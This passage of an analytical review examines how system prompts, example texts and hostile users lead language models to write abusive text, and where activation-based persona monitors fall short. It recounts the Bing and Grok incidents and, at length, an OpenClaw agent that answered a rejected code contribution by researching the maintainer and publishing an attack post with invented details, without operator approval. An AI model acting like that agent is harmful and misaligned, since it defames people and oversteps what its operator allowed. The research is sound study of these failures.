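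A vector is most useful as a warning if it shows a prompt's effect before the model replies. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested this with Llama-3.2-3B in *Neural Transparency*. They had another model write system prompts that expressed a trait at levels from 1 to 5, with five prompts at each level. They then took the activations at the last token of each system prompt, before any user message, and projected them onto the trait's vector.

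The vectors detected system prompts that called for toxicity more reliably than ones that called for sycophancy. Reliability was measured by *R*², the share of the variation in the projections explained by the intended level of the trait. *R*² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for toxicity and four other traits, including empathy and formality. It was about 0.56 for sycophancy and 0.34 for hallucination (making up facts).

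These figures probably overstate how well the method would work as an alarm. Karny and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best average fit to the same kind of prompts. Short prompts also scored higher than long ones with the same meaning. Most importantly, they compared the projections with the level each prompt was meant to express and did not check the chatbot's replies, which can contain very little sarcasm even when the system prompt asks for a lot.

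*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models (2026)* provides some evidence linking the evil vector to behaviour. The experiment used a model further trained to act maliciously whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The malice in its replies and their projection onto the evil vector both stayed near normal without the trigger and rose sharply with it. But because the model was trained to switch persona and the projections came from replies it had already written, the result doesn't show how much warning the vector would give in an ordinary chat.

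### What a single direction can miss

The extraction method works only if the model writes examples of the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested it on 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Sycophancy, sarcasm and impoliteness were weak by default in both models and increased with steering. gpt-oss-20b refused to write any examples of "evil" when the word was in its system prompt, so there was nothing to average. But a vector from a retrained version of the same model could bring out the trait in the original. Failure to find a vector for a trait is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the disposition.

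*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates? (2026)* reports that examples of sycophancy fell into two separate clusters in two small Llama models. Detectors trained on one cluster worked very well within it but poorly on the other. Praising a bad poem and giving in on a point of arithmetic are both sycophancy, but they could plausibly involve different activity in the model. A monitor built from examples of one kind could therefore miss the other.

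Representing personas in general may take more than one direction. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models (2026)* examined three families of chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights and found that information about the persona kept improving predictions up to about ten directions. It did not test effects on behaviour. Lu and colleagues themselves think the assumption of a single straight line for the assistant is probably flawed.

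The line also changes with the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B using only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about as close as two runs of their own procedure, so the original result does not depend on the full list of 275 characters. They then repeated the work in 30 other languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Two Swahili runs agreed with each other at 0.886, which makes random variation an unlikely explanation. (A model translated all the prompts, and nobody checked the translations.)

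Similarity was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. In those languages, the model's default activity also lay further from the assistant end of the English axis, even before any conversation had moved it. Someone who monitored a Swahili chat with the English axis might mistake this offset for drift in the first reply. The choice of axis had a small but measurable effect on behaviour. When Yoo and colleagues prompted the model to play a harmful character and also steered it away from the assistant, steering along each language's own axis produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis.

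Nearly all of this work concerns open-weight models of moderate size, because outsiders cannot record the activations of commercial ones. The three models Lu and colleagues tested were not leading ones even at the time, and they left out models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic can examine its own models, and in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. That makes it more plausible that commercial models also represent personas in a measurable way, but they studied emotions rather than personas, so the finding does not show that Claude has an Assistant Axis like Qwen's.

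The most direct challenge comes from Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, a benchmark for persona drift in long programming sessions. After part of such a session had moved Qwen 3 32B away from the assistant persona, they steered it back along Lu and colleagues' axis. As they steered more strongly, the projection recovered smoothly, but a judge model rated the replies slightly less like the default assistant's. One sign of the default assistant was saying it had no favourite programming language.

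Ding and colleagues tested only one layer and four doses, one of which was zero. With so few doses, the fall could easily be chance, and they did not check separately whether steering had made the replies less fluent. Lu and colleagues had changed behaviour by steering at a single layer, but they measured whether the model took on a role or gave harmful help, which is quite different from whether it admits to liking Python. They had to apply activation capping, which stops the projection from falling below a set level, at several layers at once to get useful effects. Ding and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the layer and doses they tested. Their result still means that an operator who sees the projection return to normal has to check the replies.

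## How assigned personas and hostile exchanges produce abusive language

Text in the context window can lead a model to write abuse in several ways. Suppose a letting agency uses an agent to answer its tenants' emails. The agency might put "be brutal with late payers" in the system prompt, or paste in fifty old emails by a manager who bullied tenants and tell the agent to match their style. Even if it does neither, a tenant with a broken boiler might send the agent one insult after another. Any of these could lead to the same nasty email. The agency can delete the instruction or choose better examples, but it can't stop tenants from insulting the agent.

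### Instructions to play a character

In the best-known experiment on instructions, *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) used the system prompt to tell ChatGPT to speak as a particular person, such as the boxer Muhammad Ali, and collected more than half a million replies. Depending on the persona, toxicity (rude, insulting or hateful text, which researchers normally score with software) rose by up to six times. Naming a person doesn't instruct the model to insult people, so the model apparently filled in the rest of the character itself, as the Bayesian account would predict.

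ChatGPT was about three times as toxic about some groups, including certain races, as about others, whichever persona it was assigned. The persona, set in the system prompt, affected how much abuse ChatGPT wrote, but its choice of targets seems to have come largely from its training.

OpenAI has since replaced that version of ChatGPT, and newer models vary in how they respond to such instructions. For example, gpt-oss-20b refused to be "evil", while Qwen 3 32B accepted the role of a demon. If xAI's explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts is right, such instructions could still easily make at least one commercial model abusive two years after the ChatGPT experiment.

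### Discrimination without abuse

An assigned persona can also make a model discriminate politely. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on ordinary reasoning questions from 24 datasets while they answered as one of 19 personas, each defined by a trait such as race, religion or disability. The models rejected the stereotype that Black people are less skilled at mathematics when asked about it directly, but a model told to answer as a Black person would sometimes decline a question on the grounds that it required mathematical knowledge. ChatGPT-3.5 showed bias under 80% of the personas, and its performance fell by more than 70% on some datasets. GPT-4 Turbo was the least biased of the four but still showed bias under 42% of the personas.

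Few operators would tell a customer-service agent to be a person of a particular religion, but many agents have this kind of information about their users, and its position in the context can matter. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models with 50 demographic groups, putting the same information about the user either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. The position changed how the models described the user and what they decided in test scenarios. Because the weights and the information were the same, this is strictly a context effect, and users would struggle to detect it.

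A test from Singapore gives some idea of the tendencies that such prompts can bring out. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) gave six models hateful statements with the name of the group removed. The models could fill the blank with one of fifteen vulnerable groups or say that they were not sure. In English, Qwen2.5-7B picked a group for 0.3% of the statements, GPT-4o mini for 3%, Llama-3.1-8B for 27% and SeaLLM, a model adapted to Southeast Asian languages, for 33%. Mistral-7B chose only racial groups, while SEA-LION, another regional model, nearly always chose a group defined by gender. Hu and colleagues counted invalid answers as neutral, and most answers were invalid, so a model that failed to follow the format could look unbiased.

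### Examples to imitate

Models readily continue abusive text that someone else has started. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave seven open models the beginnings of sentences and scored how often and how strongly their completions were toxic. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 99% after toxic openings and 20% after harmless ones. The instruction-trained version scored 63% and 3%. Instruction training therefore helped a good deal, but the test is harsh, because an opening such as a string of obscenities about the police leaves few polite ways to finish the sentence.

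Hu and colleagues ran a second test in which models could more easily avoid hateful language. Speaker A made a hateful statement about some group, and the model wrote speaker B's reply, which could be an objection. In one condition the model was given only A's statement, while in the other it was first given two sample exchanges, written by the researchers, in which B answered with hate. Since A's statements were the same in both conditions, the difference shows the effect of the examples. The table gives the percentage of hateful replies without and with the examples in three of the five languages.

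| Model | English | Chinese | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | 0.31 → 8.78 | 0.93 → 61.52 | 0.11 → 58.42 |
| SeaLLM | 2.89 → 2.26 | 7.46 → 11.01 | 14.64 → 19.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.22 → 0.74 | 0.28 → 10.45 | 7.86 → 11.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 → 0.12 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 22.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 → 3.74 | 1.59 → 14.32 | 3.96 → 14.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.53 |

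Hu and colleagues write that hateful replies increased in every model and language, but their figures include exceptions. SeaLLM became slightly less hateful in English, and GPT-4o mini never wrote a hateful reply in English, Chinese or Malay. The size of the effect also varied widely. The two examples together raised the log odds of a hateful reply by about 5.1 for SEA-LION in Chinese and about 0.4 for GPT-4o mini in Tamil. Results for the same model also differed by language. After seeing the examples, Qwen wrote no hateful replies in Chinese but wrote them more than a fifth of the time in Tamil.

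GPT-4o mini also judged its own replies, so it may have been lenient. The test counted a reply as hateful only if it contained or promoted toxic language about a protected group. If B had called A a pathetic bigot, the reply would have been hostile but not counted as hateful.

In practice, examples usually come with other information about a person. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,186 real users of X, drawn from a collection of 21 million interactions about the 2024 US presidential election. Each simulated user replied to a post that the real user had answered, so the researchers could compare the two replies. They used six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families. In one condition, the model received only the user's political leaning. In the other, it received the user's nickname, profile text and a sample of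 past posts, and had to infer the user's leaning.

The label alone had little effect on most of the models, which wrote replies from across the political spectrum, but past posts had a large effect. When DeepSeek imitated Republican users, the share of its replies that matched their politics rose from about 45% with the label to 95% with the posts. The posts also led it to make neutral users sound partisan, and the share of neutral replies it wrote for them fell from 71% to 13%. The simulated users also became more toxic and used too many partisan hashtags, emojis and emotional phrases. Nudo and colleagues use the term *generative exaggeration* for the way the models amplify a person's most noticeable traits. The models caricatured users on both sides, but they exaggerated right-leaning users more.

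The models' replies were more partisan and ruder than the originals, which suggests that the models inferred a type of person from the posts, such as the angry partisan, and wrote what that type would say rather than only copying. However, the second condition added a nickname and a profile as well as posts, so the nickname and profile could account for some of the change. The simulated users were also replying to political posts, some of which were presumably provocative.

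This matters to operators when someone asks an agent to "write like me". If the letting agency's manager was rude in one email out of five, an agent that learns from those emails could be rude more often than he was, even though nobody told it to be rude.

### Answering rudeness with rudeness

People usually feel some pressure to match the tone of whoever they are talking to. The linguists Jonathan Culpeper and Vittorio Tantucci describe this *reciprocity* as a kind of bookkeeping, in which a compliment creates a credit that the other person ought to repay and an insult creates a debt. Even declining to return an insult depends on reciprocity, because it only counts as taking the high ground if everyone expected retaliation. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (Tantucci and Culpeper, 2026) tests whether ChatGPT also follows this pattern.

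The researchers started with five real arguments over parking, which people at the scene had filmed and put on YouTube. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT 4.0 everything the people had said so far and asked for "the most plausible response" from the next speaker. Then they moved on to the next real turn, so the argument took its original course whatever ChatGPT wrote. This gave them a ChatGPT version of each reply to compare with the human one.

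Tantucci and Culpeper scored every turn with a formula:

impoliteness = 2 × (impolite constructions) + (impolite words) + (1 if the turn targets "you") + (scaled word count)

An impolite construction is a stock pattern such as "you are a ..." followed by an insult. "You fucking idiot" gets two points for the construction, two for the words and one for "you", for a total of five before the adjustment for length. In one dispute, a passer-by told a driver that her mouth was disgusting and that she ought to be ashamed, and scored 9.5. A driver's opponent who only said "No" scored −1.3. The formula measures how much conventional rudeness a turn contains. It leaves out sarcasm and innuendo, which the researchers recorded separately as *implicational impoliteness*.

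The researchers coded ChatGPT's turns by hand. Checks on a fifth of the data showed good agreement between coders (0.87 for counts and 0.74 for categories such as sarcasm). But they had already coded the human turns for an earlier study, so they knew which turns came from ChatGPT.

The table shows the averages their regressions predict for a single turn. Each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true difference, if the statistical model is right.

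| Measure | ChatGPT | People | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impoliteness score | 1.04 | 1.57 | 0.53 (0.08 to 0.97) |
| Impolite words | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Impoliteness relative to the turn answered | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 (−0.44 to 0.65) |
| Chance of an implied insult | 27% | 9% | −1.25 in log odds (−1.79 to −0.74) |

ChatGPT was less rude than the people, mainly because it swore less, but it was about three times as likely to insult someone by implication. For example, when one man threatened to smash another's glasses into his face, ChatGPT replied "real tough guy, aren't you?", while the real reply was a short obscenity.

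It is unclear whether sarcasm of this kind is gentler than an open insult. In both the human and the ChatGPT versions, less rudeness tended to follow implied insults than open ones, so the sarcasm could have calmed things down. But Tantucci and Culpeper also cite a small earlier study in which people judged unconventional insults to be more impolite than stock ones. A swear-word filter would miss the remark about the tough guy, which is a problem for anyone who monitors an agent's messages.

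The third row of the table shows reciprocity, where zero means that a turn was as rude as the turn it answered. ChatGPT's average was close to zero, which Tantucci and Culpeper take to mean that it normally matched the other speaker's rudeness. The data are too sparse to be sure, since ChatGPT's true average could lie anywhere from −0.52 to 0.40. It could have fallen half a point short on average, which is roughly what its lower overall score would suggest.

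The researchers consider escalation their most important finding. ChatGPT's impoliteness rose by about 0.08 points per turn, and late in the disputes it produced "you speccy little gobshite" and a threat to key someone's car. They argue that the conversation so far can override the model's training in politeness, and that any system designed to be both humanlike and well behaved will have this conflict. Lancaster University's publicity piece, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, went further and announced that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge", which the experiment did not measure.

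The escalation is less certain than the quotations make it look. The interval for the increase runs from 0.01 to 0.14 points per turn, so a one-point rise could take seven turns or a hundred. Longer replies also score higher under the formula, even if they are no ruder. And the regression includes the turn number but not how rude the previous message was. Arguments like these tend to get worse, so ChatGPT was often answering something nastier at turn twenty than at turn two. It might have replied just as rudely to the same insult at the start.

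An experimenter could test whether the earlier turns matter by replacing them with a civil discussion about parking while keeping the latest insult the same. If ChatGPT's reply became milder, the earlier turns would be responsible for the harsher language, but if it didn't change, the last insult would be enough to explain it.

### Simulating a quarrel and taking part in one

Tantucci and Culpeper asked ChatGPT what an angry stranger in a car park would plausibly say next, and a line about a speccy little gobshite is a good answer. A novelist who writes the same line has not insulted anybody. By this reasoning, the study measured how well ChatGPT can simulate a quarrel and provides little evidence of how it would treat its own user.

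Some details of the study support the objection, because they make ChatGPT look like an assistant doing a writing task, with no persona drift at all. It sometimes checked with the researchers that the offensive material was for an academic project and would not cause harm. When they asked it to explain its choice after each reply, it discussed, like a linguistics tutor, whether speaker C would do better to escalate or to justify himself. It was courteous to the researchers in the same conversation in which it wrote abuse for the characters.

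Tantucci and Culpeper also describe a more direct test by Quan and Chen (2025), who sent ChatGPT 4.0 their own impolite prompts. Its replies were less engaged than its replies to polite prompts, but they were not clearly rude. A less engaged reply is still worse for the user, but it is much milder than a threat to his car.

Tantucci and Culpeper partly anticipate this objection, stressing that they never asked ChatGPT to reproduce the human conversations, only to respond to each turn in its own way. The objection still holds, because the prompt named the speaker whose response ChatGPT was to write. It holds even if a model's ordinary replies are also lines for a character, as in the role-play account of Shanahan and colleagues, because the character in the car park was an angry motorist and we want to know what the assistant would do.

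Agents often write on someone else's behalf. If the letting agency's manager tells his agent to deal with an abusive tenant for him, the agent has to write a plausible reply from an annoyed manager, which is close to the task in the experiment. The effect on the tenant is the same whether the model was simulating anger or had drifted from the assistant persona.

A model's training still affects what it writes when it simulates a person. The motorists ChatGPT simulated were milder than the real ones. In the Singapore test, the models also wrote lines for a speaker in an ugly conversation, but most of them almost never produced hateful text in English without the hateful examples. Danilov and colleagues found that some of the assistant's features stay active when a model plays a role.

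The study has no evidence that ChatGPT retaliates when its user insults it, so the objection succeeds against that claim. It is much weaker against the claim that an agent writing for other people can become abusive in their quarrels. A follow-up could use the same insults in three settings: ChatGPT writes a motorist's next line, the user insults ChatGPT directly, or ChatGPT answers a hostile stranger under its own name. If ChatGPT were abusive only when writing for the motorist, operators of ordinary chatbots would have little reason to worry about their chatbots returning insults.

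### How often people abuse chatbots

Hostile messages from users are common. In November 2026 the analytics company Searchable published a study of 8 million messages sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude over the previous year. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) reported that a third of US chatbot users had sworn at or insulted their chatbots. The Ukrainian news report *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (24 Канал, 2026) gave the average as 19.1 abusive expressions per 10,000 words.

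*近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the same study, attributes 52% of the hostile messages to chatbots that ignored instructions, gave wrong or invented answers, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture from the chatbot.

Swearing went with worse results. By the end of the conversation, 24 Канал reports, the chatbot had fixed 31% of the problems that users complained about with swearing and 41% of those they complained about calmly. It had left 35% and 24% unfixed. (葉 gives 24% and 35% as the shares that were solved, probably by confusing them with the shares left unfixed.)

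Rudeness may make chatbots less helpful, but the difficulty of the problems could also explain these figures. People are more likely to swear at the fourth failed attempt than at the first, and a chatbot that has failed to solve a problem three times will often fail again. Separating the two explanations would require sending the same complaint about the same error with and without the swearing. The figures show that many context windows contain abuse, but because they cover only whether the chatbot solved the problem, they don't show how often a model is abusive in return.

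Ordinary users also differ from the people in the parking disputes, who said nothing kind to each other. A survey by the software company Tidio found that most people have sworn at a chatbot at least once, but TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* notes that many are rude and polite in the same conversation. A typical context may therefore contain a curse followed two messages later by a thank-you. The thanks should partly offset the curse if reciprocity depends on the whole history, but the order would matter more if it depends mainly on the latest message.

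An Anthropic policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Claude. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (CubicleZombie, 2026) explains that users may still express ordinary frustration and criticism. Anthropic's stated reason for the ban is uncertainty about whether Claude could be conscious, not concern that Claude will be abusive in return.

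Models sometimes swear without any hostile text to prompt them. The testing company Vals found that several newer models curse in their recorded internal reasoning when a task is going badly. One of them, Inkling 2 Small, wrote "fuck" 316 times in 2,655 runs, but *Sweary AI* (Wilton, 2026) notes that 241 of those came from two runs that had got out of control. Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals report, told *The Economist* that models do this "mostly to themselves" (TechSpot, *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing*, 2026). Swearing at code that won't work insults nobody, so a researcher who measured hostility by counting swear words would overstate Inkling's hostility and miss that of ChatGPT's sarcastic motorist.

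## Hostile behaviour in released systems

Experimenters can change one part of a model's context and keep the rest the same, but when a released product becomes hostile, several things have usually changed at once. The operator holds most of the records, so outsiders have to work from screenshots, public posts and the operator's explanation. Enough of this material survives to examine Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, xAI's Grok in 2025, and the coding agent that attacked a volunteer software maintainer in 2026.

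### Bing's long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft let a limited group of people try a chat version of its search engine, Bing. One of them was Matt O'Brien, who covers technology for the Associated Press. The chatbot complained to him about news stories on its mistakes, denied the mistakes and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods. It became more hostile when he asked it to explain itself. WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* reports that the chatbot called him ugly, short, overweight and unathletic, then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s.

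Other odd replies were not hostile. When a *New York Times* reporter asked the chatbot about its inner desires, it said it loved him. According to *Bing Unbound*, the chatbot also told him that he and his wife did not love each other and had just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner.

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first seven days of testing, Microsoft reported that in sessions of fifteen or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replying in the wrong tone. Microsoft suggested this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reciprocated the tone of the messages it received. Microsoft expected few people to see this, because it took a lot of prompting.

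Microsoft then limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It also cleared the context at the end of every session. It soon raised the session limit to 6 turns and let users choose "Precise", "Balanced" or "Creative" replies.

The session limits could not show whether long conversations led to hostile replies by confusing the model or by giving a quarrel time to build up, because both explanations predict fewer hostile replies in a five-turn session. Microsoft's posts contain no figures for how often the chatbot became hostile in short and long sessions.

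Reciprocity also does not explain the two reporters' conversations well. The *New York Times* reporter had not declared his love for Bing, and the accounts of O'Brien's conversation do not mention him insulting it. Both conversations were about the chatbot itself. Lu and colleagues later found that demands for a model to describe its inner experience tended to precede drift, and something similar may have happened here. Bing could also search the web, so articles about its own failures could enter its context and lead it to complain about them.

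### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where it replies publicly when users tag it. The context for each reply includes the thread, so strangers write much of that context.

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic tropes. In one thread, Grok made an insinuating remark about the Jewish-sounding surname of an account that had celebrated the deaths of children in floods in Texas. When a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, Grok chose Hitler. Turkey blocked the chatbot that week for insulting the country's president.

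Outsiders could see some of the changes because xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts since May. It started doing so after Grok kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an employee's unauthorised edit. On 6 July, two days before the worst posts, the company added an instruction that Grok should not "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. It removed the line on 8 July. Many people concluded that this line had caused the outburst.

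xAI blamed something else. In the statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes, the company described a code update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours, which means until about 3 p.m. the next day. The update had accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's context. xAI stressed that this code was independent of the language model itself.

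One line in the old instructions, also reported in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, said that Grok tells it like it is and is not afraid to offend the politically correct. This line came from a different place than the published one about politically incorrect claims, though the two are easy to confuse. Other old instructions told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering and to reply like a human in an engaging way. According to xAI, Grok had put matching the thread ahead of its usual values, even when the thread was extremist.

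xAI said it had found the responsible lines through ablations, that is, by removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changed. This same-weights test is the right way to investigate. But xAI did not publish the results, so we do not know how many times it ran each version, how often Grok was antisemitic with and without each line, or whether it tested the "politically incorrect" line.

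The timing gives xAI's account some support. The published line had been in place for more than a day before the update, but the praise of Hitler came only after the old instructions were added, so the published line was probably not enough on its own. It was still in the prompt for most or all of the 16 hours, so it could have contributed. In the Bayesian account, two instructions to be less careful about giving offence could together make a bigot the most likely speaker, although the assistant would still be the most likely with either one alone.

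Other evidence is harder to reconcile with simple mirroring. Over the weekend before the update, Grok had already told users that Jewish executives dominated Hollywood studios. The historian Angus Johnston also pointed out that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok had introduced the antisemitism itself. Nobody had posted anything bigoted earlier in the thread, and several users objected without effect. In the thread about the floods, Grok was answering a post that was hateful but not antisemitic, so an instruction to match the tone can explain why the reply was vicious but not why it targeted Jews.

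Part of the explanation must then lie elsewhere, most likely in the weights, as it seemed to for ChatGPT's choice of targets in the experiment on assigned personas. Researchers could check this by giving the old instructions and the same threads to several companies' models. If the other models became rude but not antisemitic, it would be misleading to call the episode independent of the model.

Within days, xAI deleted the old code, removed the published line, rebuilt the surrounding system and released a new model, Grok 4. Grok stopped calling itself MechaHitler, but any of these changes might have been the cause.

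Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". If he was right, the abuse began as sycophancy, and some of the users who received it were delighted.

*The New York Times* later put 41 political questions to Grok under different versions of the published prompt. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Short edits to a system prompt can therefore change a model's answers on many political questions, and in directions that the editor may not have wanted. But these were calm survey questions without a hostile thread above them, so the comparison doesn't show which line of the prompt produced the posts about Hitler.

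Users soon noticed that Grok 4 often looked up Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions, although nothing in its prompt told it to. xAI changed the prompt but said it was also working on a fix to the underlying model (The Decoder, 2025). Grok 4 also sometimes gave its surname as Hitler. xAI explained that the model, having no surname, had searched the web and found posts about MechaHitler. The old instructions were gone by then, but what Grok had written under them was now on the web and could enter a newer model's context through search.

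### The rejected code and the attack on Scott Shambaugh

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts. People download it about 130 million times a month, and volunteers maintain it. In early 2026 the volunteers were receiving a lot of poor code written by AI, so they required every contribution to have a human who could show that they understood the changes. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* preserves the first account by Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer at the centre of the case.

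Shambaugh had found a small way to speed up matplotlib, measured the gain and written up the solution. He could have made the change himself in less time, but he left it as a "good first issue", a task that maintainers set aside to help newcomers learn to contribute.

MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent using the account crabby-rathbun, took up the issue. The agent replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three places and reported that this cut the operation's time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the request because the issue was for human contributors. He and the other maintainers later agreed that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from a person either.

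The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had searched Shambaugh's record, and it portrayed him as a hypocrite because he had contributed speed improvements himself, including one of 25%. It accused him of prejudice and speculated that he was insecure and was protecting his fiefdom. It also searched the internet for personal information about him and stated invented details as fact. It then posted a comment under the closed request that addressed Shambaugh by name and linked to the blog post.

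In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent described what it had done. Under the heading "Counterattack", it listed the steps as if for an engineering job: write the post, publish it, comment with the link, make it a permanent record. The lessons it recorded included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It planned to watch whether Shambaugh "doubles down". It also noted that it had to repost the comment because it first got the web address wrong.

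Later the same day, the agent published a "truce". It admitted that it had crossed a line, apologised under the closed request and promised to do better at reading projects' policies. It left the original attack online and kept offering code to other projects.

Shambaugh estimates in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked to its post without the rest of the story. The news site Ars Technica then covered the affair in an article that included fake quotations from Shambaugh. It admitted that an AI tool had made them up and withdrew the article.

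Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could help with scientific software. The agent ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of its reach. It received scheduled reminders to look for projects, fix bugs and answer comments, and had instructions to blog often about its work. The operator also switched it between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did.

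According to the statement, the operator rarely sent more than ten words at a time. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the usual answer was "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said that the only guidance afterwards was "you should act more professional". (A third denial, about telling the agent what to say, lacks its "not" in the copy that Shambaugh published, presumably because of a typing slip.)

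### The agent's personality file

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the text of this file is already in an OpenClaw agent's context when it starts, so the agent does not decide to read it. The table compares the lines most relevant to the attack with OpenClaw's default file.

| Rathbun's file | Default file | Possible effect after the rejection |
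|---|---|---|
| "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | "You're becoming someone." | Makes a rejection of the code an affront to the character |
| "Have strong opinions." | "Have opinions" | Favours an accusation over a question |
| "Don't stand down." | No equivalent | Favours continuing the dispute |
| "Be resourceful." | "Be resourceful before asking" | Favours investigating Shambaugh over consulting the operator |
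| "Call things out." | No equivalent | Concerns the user's own mistakes, but is easy to extend to a stranger's |
| "Champion Free Speech." | No equivalent | Supplies a principle to defend in public |
| "Don't be an asshole." | No equivalent | Should discourage the attack |

"Don't stand down" is the line that most obviously fits what happened. The full instruction is not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" the agent, and to push back when necessary. It applies only if the agent is right but gives no way to check, and a model that has just measured a 36% improvement has some reason to think it is right. The mention of bullying may matter more, because it prepares the agent to see other people's decisions as attempts to intimidate it. Closing a request because its author is an AI is easy to see that way.

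"Don't be an asshole" appears further down the file, under the heading "The Only Real Rule", with an instruction not to leak private information. Everything else, according to the file, is "fair game". On an ordinary reading, the rule forbids what the agent did. But the rule depends on the agent's judgement of its own conduct, and the agent presented itself in its posts as the victim of discrimination. People who write angry public letters seldom think they are behaving badly. A rule against publishing anything about a named person without the operator's approval would have been much harder to reinterpret.

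The file's instructions to be brief had no visible effect. The agent was told that brevity was "mandatory" and to use one sentence wherever one would do, yet it wrote 1,100 words about a closed request. So the agent wasn't simply carrying out the file's commands. If we read the file as evidence about a character, it describes a brilliant, foul-mouthed programmer who never backs down. For decades, programmers like this have written long public denunciations of the maintainers who rejected their work, and many of these denunciations are in models' training data.

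The instructions missing from Rathbun's file may have mattered as much as those added to it. OpenClaw's default file includes instructions to be careful with anything public and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. Rathbun's file contains neither, though the operator's habit of answering "dont ask me" would have weakened them anyway. The agent also had a blog and a standing instruction to use it, so publishing would not have been an unusual step. An agent with the same file but no blog might have left only a resentful comment.

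Shambaugh finds the file remarkable mainly because it is so ordinary. It contains no elaborate tricks for getting around a model's training and no instruction to be cruel, and it even includes the phrase "charm over cruelty". OpenClaw's personality guide encourages similar changes, so many agents presumably run with files like this one and have never attacked anybody. The file may have raised the chance of an attack while leaving it low. We cannot tell from one incident whether an agent like this would do the same after one rejection in three or one in ten thousand.

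### Who was behind the attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, meaning that its operator neither ordered nor approved the post. He gives a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack or approved it as it happened, and a 5% chance that a human posing as an AI wrote the post or got it from a chatbot. These are the target's own estimates, but he gives evidence for each, including some that counts against his view.

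The evidence against a human impostor is good. Shambaugh collected the account's activity data from GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, and found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack 8 hours into this stretch. The agent researched its target and wrote posts of around a thousand words faster than a person could have by hand. The posts also have the dashes, bold type and tidy lists typical of a language model's text, whereas the operator's statement rambles and has spelling mistakes.

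The pattern of activity distinguishes an agent from a person, but it hardly helps determine whether the agent acted on its own or on the operator's orders. An agent that runs for 59 hours can still receive a message from its operator in the eighth hour. An instruction such as "Write something about this guy" would take a few seconds to type and would leave no trace on GitHub, and the model would still have done the research and the writing.

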